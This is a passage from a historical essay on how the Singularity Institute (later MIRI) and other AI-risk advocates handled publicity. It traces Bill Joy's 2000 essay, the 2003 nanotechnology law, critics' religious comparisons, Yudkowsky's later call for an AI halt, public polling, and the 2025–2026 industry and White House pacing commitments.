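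The meeting also counts against publicity. The institute wanted someone to build safe AI before anyone built unsafe AI, but by February 2011 its own Summit had helped a general AI project find money. That month, six months after the Summit, its staff told Karnofsky that they were wary of publishing knowledge useful for building general AI because it might "work directly against our mission".

DeepMind's founders were concerned about the danger. In 2011 Legg told LessWrong readers that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, and the founders reportedly asked Google to set up an ethics board as part of the sale. From the institute's point of view, investors could have backed less cautious people. But funding a careful company can also make its rivals hurry. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to dominate the field. In February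 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter, at least partly as praise, that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate general AI than anyone else, and mentioned DeepMind's funding as one example.

How much the Summit sped up progress depends on what Hassabis would have done without it. It made little difference if another investor would have backed him a few months later, but it may have mattered a great deal if Thiel was the only rich person willing to take the risk in 2010. Even if the Summit did speed up progress, whether the result was bad depends on how much safety work the founders did with the money and on who would have led the field in their place.

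### Selling the Summit

In mid-2012 Singularity University, a Californian organisation that teaches business leaders about fast-changing technologies, offered to buy the Summit. Kurzweil had co-founded the university and was its chancellor. Muehlhauser later wrote that the institute would have kept running the conference if the sale had fallen through.

Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on 6 December and said it was also buying the Singularity Institute's brand and web address, singularity.org. Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that the money would help the institute hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. The group that had complained about Kurzweil's use of the word sold the name to an organisation he had helped to found. *The Singularity Wars*, an observer's account, praises the two sides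 for settling the matter without a squabble.

In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser told supporters that the previous 12 years had been largely "movement-building", which was needed to create a community of supporters and a pool of possible researchers. The newsletter announces "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", because qualified researchers were now available if the institute could afford them. Most of the proceeds from the Summit went into a separate fund for a team to work on Friendly AI, the institute's term for self-improving AI with humane values.

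On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To explain the choice, MIRI (2013) cited market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They also thought a general name would still fit if the organisation's work changed. MIRI compared its new name with those of university centres such as the Stanford AI Laboratory.

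The researchers' answers are relevant to the recruiting argument. Enthusiasts can easily find an institute named after the singularity, but some of the people it most wanted to hire might have been embarrassed to put the name on a CV. Publicity that attracts believers can therefore put off specialists, and an organisation that counts only the people who join will not notice this.

In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for doing less public outreach. It wasn't clear that more outreach would achieve much, and two newer groups, at Oxford and Cambridge, were also beginning to explain the risks of AI to the public, with a prestige that MIRI could not match. The second reason concerned who should explain the risks, and was compatible with the view that someone should.

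MIRI wanted mathematicians most. Its broader arguments depended on several disputed assumptions about minds and values, but a mathematician could understand a clearly stated problem without accepting any of them, and might work on it just because it was interesting. MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

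MIRI held five research workshops in 2013, and 35 researchers attended. It opened applications online in June and had received 227 serious ones by December. It judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop. MIRI had had little or no contact with about half of the 23 before, so the workshops brought in new people. But nearly all the participants were under 30, and only three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. Top researchers also complained to Muehlhauser that MIRI's work was not formal or clear enough.

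He also learned that year that researchers could do useful work on MIRI's problems without caring about AI, but made more progress if they thought about them from the perspective of Friendly AI. People who saw only a mathematical puzzle could work for days on something close to what MIRI cared about and still produce nothing it could use. So although MIRI could get a mathematician's attention without explaining its worries, it apparently still had to explain them to get the best work.

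In 2011 Karnofsky asked the institute for publications and other achievements that outsiders would recognise. He later ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists among its largest donors. This is some evidence that the institute's turn to academic work helped it raise money, although Karnofsky also changed his mind about AI for reasons unconnected with MIRI's papers.

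### Who would have come anyway

Measuring how many supporters publicity brought in requires knowing what they would have done without it. Suppose that 20 researchers join after reading Yudkowsky's essays. If none would otherwise have heard of the institute, the essays gained it 20 researchers. If 15 would have found it a year later through a friend, the essays gained it five researchers and brought the other 15 in a year early. The 20 researchers would give the same answers to Muehlhauser's question about first contact in both cases.

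Bill Hibbard, who criticised the institute in 2003, came to its attention by arguing with Yudkowsky on specialist mailing lists years before the first Summit, so he plainly did not need the Summit or the essays to draw him in. In 2012 the institute gave him a $1,000 prize for a paper on preventing unintended behaviour in AI, and that December it named him a research associate.

The end of the Summits is a rough test of how much donations depended on them. There was no Summit in 2013, and without the one large gift, donations would have been about 20% lower than in 2012. The missing conference may not explain that drop, because rationality training had also moved to a separate charity that raised its own money. In 2014 donors gave MIRI about $1,238,000, 23% more than in 2012, so they evidently did not need an annual conference to keep giving. Some of them may have first heard of the institute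 at a Summit years earlier, but MIRI did not start systematically asking donors what had persuaded them until after 2013, its record fundraising year.

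## Did publicity bring the opposition that insiders feared?

Publicity could bring in opponents as well as donors. Damien Sullivan had warned in 1997 that frightened people would try to stop the research, and in the *Plan* Yudkowsky had worried about laws inconvenient enough to drive the project abroad. An early test of these fears came three months after he announced the *Plan*, in Wired, the magazine through which he had hoped to convert Silicon Valley.

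### Joy's essay

Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his anxiety to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil was arguing, against the philosopher John Searle, that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, and was taken aback to hear a strong case for them from someone he respected. Kurzweil gave him part of the text of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which made him more uneasy because he felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

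One of the most reassuring popular books on the subject had therefore helped to produce its best-known opponent. Kurzweil's book even quoted the passage that troubled Joy most, which describes people handing more and more decisions to machines until they depend on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. Readers learn only on the next page that the author is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy began showing friends the passage and watching their reactions when they learned who had written it. But the computer designer Danny Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

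Joy's argument was about machines and organisms that copy themselves, because one that escaped could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might let a small group cause a catastrophe with knowledge alone. He rejected defensive shields as too slow to build and too dangerous in themselves. Instead he proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which the 1972 treaty on biological weapons and the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons had built on. He admitted that checking compliance would be much harder for commercial technologies.

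Joy wanted more publicity, and complained that there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers". His own reading shows how easily a popular book can fail to convey them, even to an expert. He read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and came away feeling calm about the future. When he reread it more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

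The proponents replied quickly to Joy. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published on the Extropy Institute's website, Max More accused him of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier work on the subject. Kurzweil answered in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The Foresight Institute collected responses, including a rebuttal by the journalist Virginia Postrel and a friendlier one from a writer who was glad that Joy was searching for answers.

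Two years later, *Singularity is a major focus of Foresight SIGs* (Angelica, 2002) announced that one session at a Foresight meeting would address why the public was hostile to "discussing or preparing for" the effects of nanotechnology. Sullivan had expected people to panic, but Foresight's organisers were apparently having trouble getting them to discuss these effects at all.

### What Congress did

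The American government was increasing its spending on nanotechnology when Joy wrote, and kept doing so afterwards. Lane and Kalil (2005) recall that President Clinton announced a national programme in January 2000 and proposed raising federal funding from $270 million to $495 million in a single year.

Joy's essay reached Congress. The House Committee on Science held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology on 9 April 2003. In the briefing at the front of *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the committee's staff wrote that many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction, but that he had energised a debate. They thought that Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about murderous swarms of tiny robots, had brought Joy's concerns to a wider public.

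The alarm had given the proponents an official audience. Two of the four witnesses before the committee were popularisers, Kurzweil and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute. The committee asked Kurzweil, among other things, how policymakers should communicate with the public. In his *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, he forecast that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s and rejected Joy's call for broad relinquishment.

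The most worried legislators asked for very little. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reports that Brad Sherman and Chris Bell, two Democrats on the committee, proposed setting aside 5% of the research money to study nanotechnology's social and ethical implications. Sherman called the technology "every bit as explosive as nuclear weapons", but he did not seek a ban. The committee voted down the proposal.

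That December the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law. The Scientist's *US Congress OKs nanotech bill* puts the spending it authorised at nearly $3.7 billion over four years, so a 5% share would have been about $184 million. Congress banned nothing, but it told the programme to consider concerns about "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", to hold public discussions such as citizens' panels, and to commission a study that covered self-replicating machines. These provisions are surprising in a science-funding law, and they suggest that someone involved had listened to Joy or Kurzweil.

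This is only limited evidence against the fear that publicity would quickly lead to a ban. The law was about nanotechnology and barely touched AI, and Yudkowsky had expected a full ban only if the singularity became a major public issue, which it had not. In a passage that the House Committee on Science reprinted, a National Academy of Sciences panel said that the nuclear and genetically modified food industries had ignored public concerns "and suffered the consequences", while molecular biologists had tried to address such concerns and start an informed discussion. If the panel was right, keeping quiet could cause the opposition it was meant to avoid.

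### "The rapture of the geeks"

Most critics in the 2000s did not want to stop anyone from building superhuman machines. They thought the idea was foolish, and many compared it to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that the faithful will be carried up to heaven before the end of the world.

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for electrical engineers, published a special report on the singularity. Glenn Zorpette, one of its editors, wrote the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*. He described the "creed of the singularitarians" and mocked their hope of uploading their minds to escape death, illness and poor mobile-phone reception. His best point was that people who are afraid of dying would not be helped by a conscious computer 400 years from now, and that the predictions conveniently fell within the lifetimes of the people making them.

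Zorpette expected "ridiculously powerful" computers to make life more interesting and did not fear the research. He complained that the science press kept publishing respectful articles about the singularity. He also gave Hanson and Vinge space in the issue. This was a fairly good result for anyone who wanted the idea to reach engineers.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann wrote a more substantial criticism for the same report, in which he denied that technology was accelerating (*Singular Simplicity*, 2008). His grandmother, born in the 1880s, had lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power arrive, and child mortality in industrial countries fall by 80%. He thought that his own lifetime, which began in 1956, had brought much less. He also objected to extending trends without asking what might change them. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from the brain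 to a computer, and four years later they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that the method would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann pointed out that this projection left out how hard the user has to concentrate to send each bit.

Nordmann worried about publicity for a reason that nobody on the mailing lists had given much thought to. He argued that talk of an almost magical transformation diverted public debate from problems that technology was already causing, and that people who believed it would be distracted rather than provoked into opposition.

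Some readers who commented on the article just listed recent inventions. One made the better argument that past acceleration was only supporting evidence and that the real question was whether anyone could build a self-improving AI, which Nordmann had hardly discussed. Yudkowsky's division of the subject into three schools leads to the same conclusion, since Nordmann had attacked accelerating change, and his grandmother's experience has little bearing on an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky even agreed with Nordmann about the past, telling Horgan that the changes between 1930 and 1970 were bigger than those between 1970 and 2010.

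Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?* conceded that middle-class life in the 1950s was about as comfortable as it is now, and blamed the opponents of technology. It complained that for everyone working on progress, somebody else believed they were saving the planet by stopping it. But it described computing as an area "without opposition", where progress had been tremendous. So one of the groups most inclined to see opponents of progress saw none in computing, the field that mattered most for AI.

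The religious comparison outlasted Nordmann's argument. In May 2011, on the eve of a predicted Second Coming, First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* listed parallels for the magazine's religious readers: both events were supposed to happen at a definite moment, and belief in both rested on faith in things nobody had seen. Some believers made the critics' work easier. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 planned to send messages about the singularity to "friends or strangers" on the first of every month, at 20:45 or earlier. In Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, an annoyed proponent insisted that the singularity was atheist, then explained that science would give people real powers in place of God's imaginary ones.

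Horgan put a version of the charge to Yudkowsky, calling the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracted people from war and climate change. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could forecast facts "by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapist whether or not machines can improve themselves explosively, so finding escapists among believers is not strong evidence either way.

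This is a good reply to anyone who treats the comparison as a refutation. But outsiders who can't judge the technical argument often trust it because clever people accept it, and they should give that less weight if those people badly want the conclusion to be true. The comparison is therefore a fair criticism of the believers' reliability, though it doesn't settle what a self-improving AI would do.

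The scholar Robert Geraci took the resemblance to religion seriously without using it as an insult. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, he argued that belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds grew out of Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, which pervade Western culture. He traced the belief's spread through Rolling Stone, IEEE Spectrum and American government reports, and thought it had become credible enough to make Singularity University possible. If he was right, the idea's religious form helped to publicise it.

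Before it changed its name, the Singularity Institute learned that publicity could embarrass the specialists it needed. This was a different harm from the one Sullivan had predicted ridicule would cause, and legislators left the institute alone.

### Yudkowsky changes sides

In January 2000, Yudkowsky wanted a singularity by 2010 and saw public opposition as a danger. By 2023, he wanted governments to stop the most advanced AI research and hoped the public would support him.

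He changed his mind about speed gradually. In the programme for the 2002 Foresight meeting, Angelica listed him as moderator of a session called "Reaching for a Swifter and Safer Singularity", so he still hoped for both speed and safety. Over the following years he gave up the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find the right goals for itself. Without that assumption, finishing early was useful only to a project that already knew how to give the machine good goals.

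Yudkowsky did not immediately turn to the public. When Horgan asked him in the mid-2010s what he would do as king of the world, he imagined a well-paid research project on an island, where people could work on AI without their publications bringing the end of the world closer. He could not see how any law he might reasonably decree would delay AI "for very long on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous".

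OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months a very large number of people had used a conversational AI. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A week later Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that six months was not enough. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and said governments should be prepared to use force to uphold it.

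In a podcast interview recorded the day after the TIME article, he explained why he had written it. He had thought governments were very unlikely to agree to stop, and had assumed the public didn't support stopping, but his friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were quite open to the idea. No one in government had contacted him in a way that suggested they understood the problem. The interviewer was surprised, having expected the unconventional people of Silicon Valley to accept such an argument first.

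The interviewer also suggested waiting for a more dangerous system before raising the alarm, since people who heard it too early might ignore it later. Yudkowsky replied that he was not claiming existing systems were dangerous, and that nobody could reliably predict what the next ones would do. He doubted that he could time public support cleverly, so he preferred to say what he thought ought to happen rather than follow the careful staging of the *Plan*.

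He changed his opinion of the public's reaction more than his prediction of it. In 2000 he expected many ordinary people to recoil from the idea of superhuman machines. This threatened his plan at the time, and he saw it as a problem to manage. In 2023 he had a new plan that needed this reaction. He heard that people were inclined to say no and thought they were being sensible, though he made clear that his evidence was hearsay.

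MIRI made the change official in its communications strategy of May 2024. Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, wrote that the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. Policymakers were the main audience. MIRI, which had cut back on outreach in 2013, now also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians want to please voters. It would leave protests and grassroots campaigning to other groups.

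Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a large commercial publisher in September 2025. They put their most shocking claim in the title, although Yudkowsky had told writers in the *Plan* to keep such material for readers who came looking for it.

Enough people bought the book soon after publication to put it on the New York Times bestseller list, but sales don't measure how many it persuaded. David Shariatmadari in The Guardian found it clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Adam Becker in The Atlantic thought it condescending and shallow. Stephen Marche, reviewing it for The New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual. The authors' work had already been compared to religion when they were promising a transformed world, before they began warning of a dead one.

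### Do views on speed decide views on publicity?

Yudkowsky's career suggests a simple explanation. People in a hurry avoid the public because it might stop them, and people who want to slow down seek it out for the same reason. His positions in 2000 and 2023 fit this well, and so does Joy's. Other cases do not:

| Who and when | What he wanted | How he regarded the public |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity as soon as possible | A majority to win over quickly |
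| Yudkowsky, 2000 | A singularity by 2010 | A possible obstacle, to approach late |
| Joy, 2000 | An end to some research | Participants in a much larger discussion |
| Yudkowsky, mid-2010s | Time to make AI safe | Of little help, since laws would not delay AI for long |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | A worldwide halt | Possible support for a ban |

Yudkowsky was in as much of a hurry in 1996 as in 2000, but in 1996 he wanted to "infect" most of humanity. By the mid-2010s he was no longer in a hurry, but he still did not campaign for public support. Kurzweil, who thought nobody could do much about the pace, spent years explaining the Singularity to everyone. Michael Anissimov wanted fewer AI projects, so he hoped few people would take self-improving AI seriously.

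What each of them expected the public to do is a better guide. The *Plan* needed a small number of programmers and donors, and everybody else could only get in the way. A worldwide ban needs the support of governments, which in democracies depend on voters. In the mid-2010s, Yudkowsky wanted slower progress but thought laws were useless, so he had no more use for a mass audience than someone who wanted faster progress. His belief that ordinary people might support a halt mattered as much to the reversal as his wish for one.

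### What people tell pollsters

Surveys broadly support what Yudkowsky's friends told him. The Pew Research Center questioned 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. Pew asked about AI in general, and most respondents were probably not thinking about an intelligence explosion.

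The Future of Life Institute asked more directly about superhuman AI in a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop such AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured the existing course of fast development with little regulation.

The institute campaigns for restrictions, and its 64% combines people who might welcome superhuman AI if it were proven safe with people who would refuse it anyway. The phrase "until it is proven safe" is also easy to agree with, because hardly anyone wants an unsafe machine. Respondents did not have to say what they would give up for a delay, or whether the issue would change their vote. The poll is decent evidence that a ban would not outrage most Americans, but much weaker evidence that they are demanding one.

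The early popularisers also deserve little credit or blame for these answers. By 2025 people had read about AI for years, used it at work and worried about their jobs. Someone who had never heard of Vinge or Kurzweil could easily have formed an opinion.

### Who is pressing for restraint?

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would give ordinary people something close to a veto, whereas the *Plan* had left them out of the main decision.

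The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern AI, as well as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Tens of thousands of others added their names. But insiders had organised the statement through the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn, the Singularity Institute donor, helped to found in 2014. The old movement had recruited some of the people who now led the opposition.

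In September 2026 the pressure came from even closer to the research. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to set a pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

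On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies were promising to police themselves. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

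Public unease may have encouraged the signatories, since executives read polls and a voluntary promise can help avoid a stricter law. But the terms are much closer to what Amodei had proposed that month than to what most people had told the Future of Life Institute they wanted. The companies accepted auditors but did not agree to wait until superhuman AI was proved safe.
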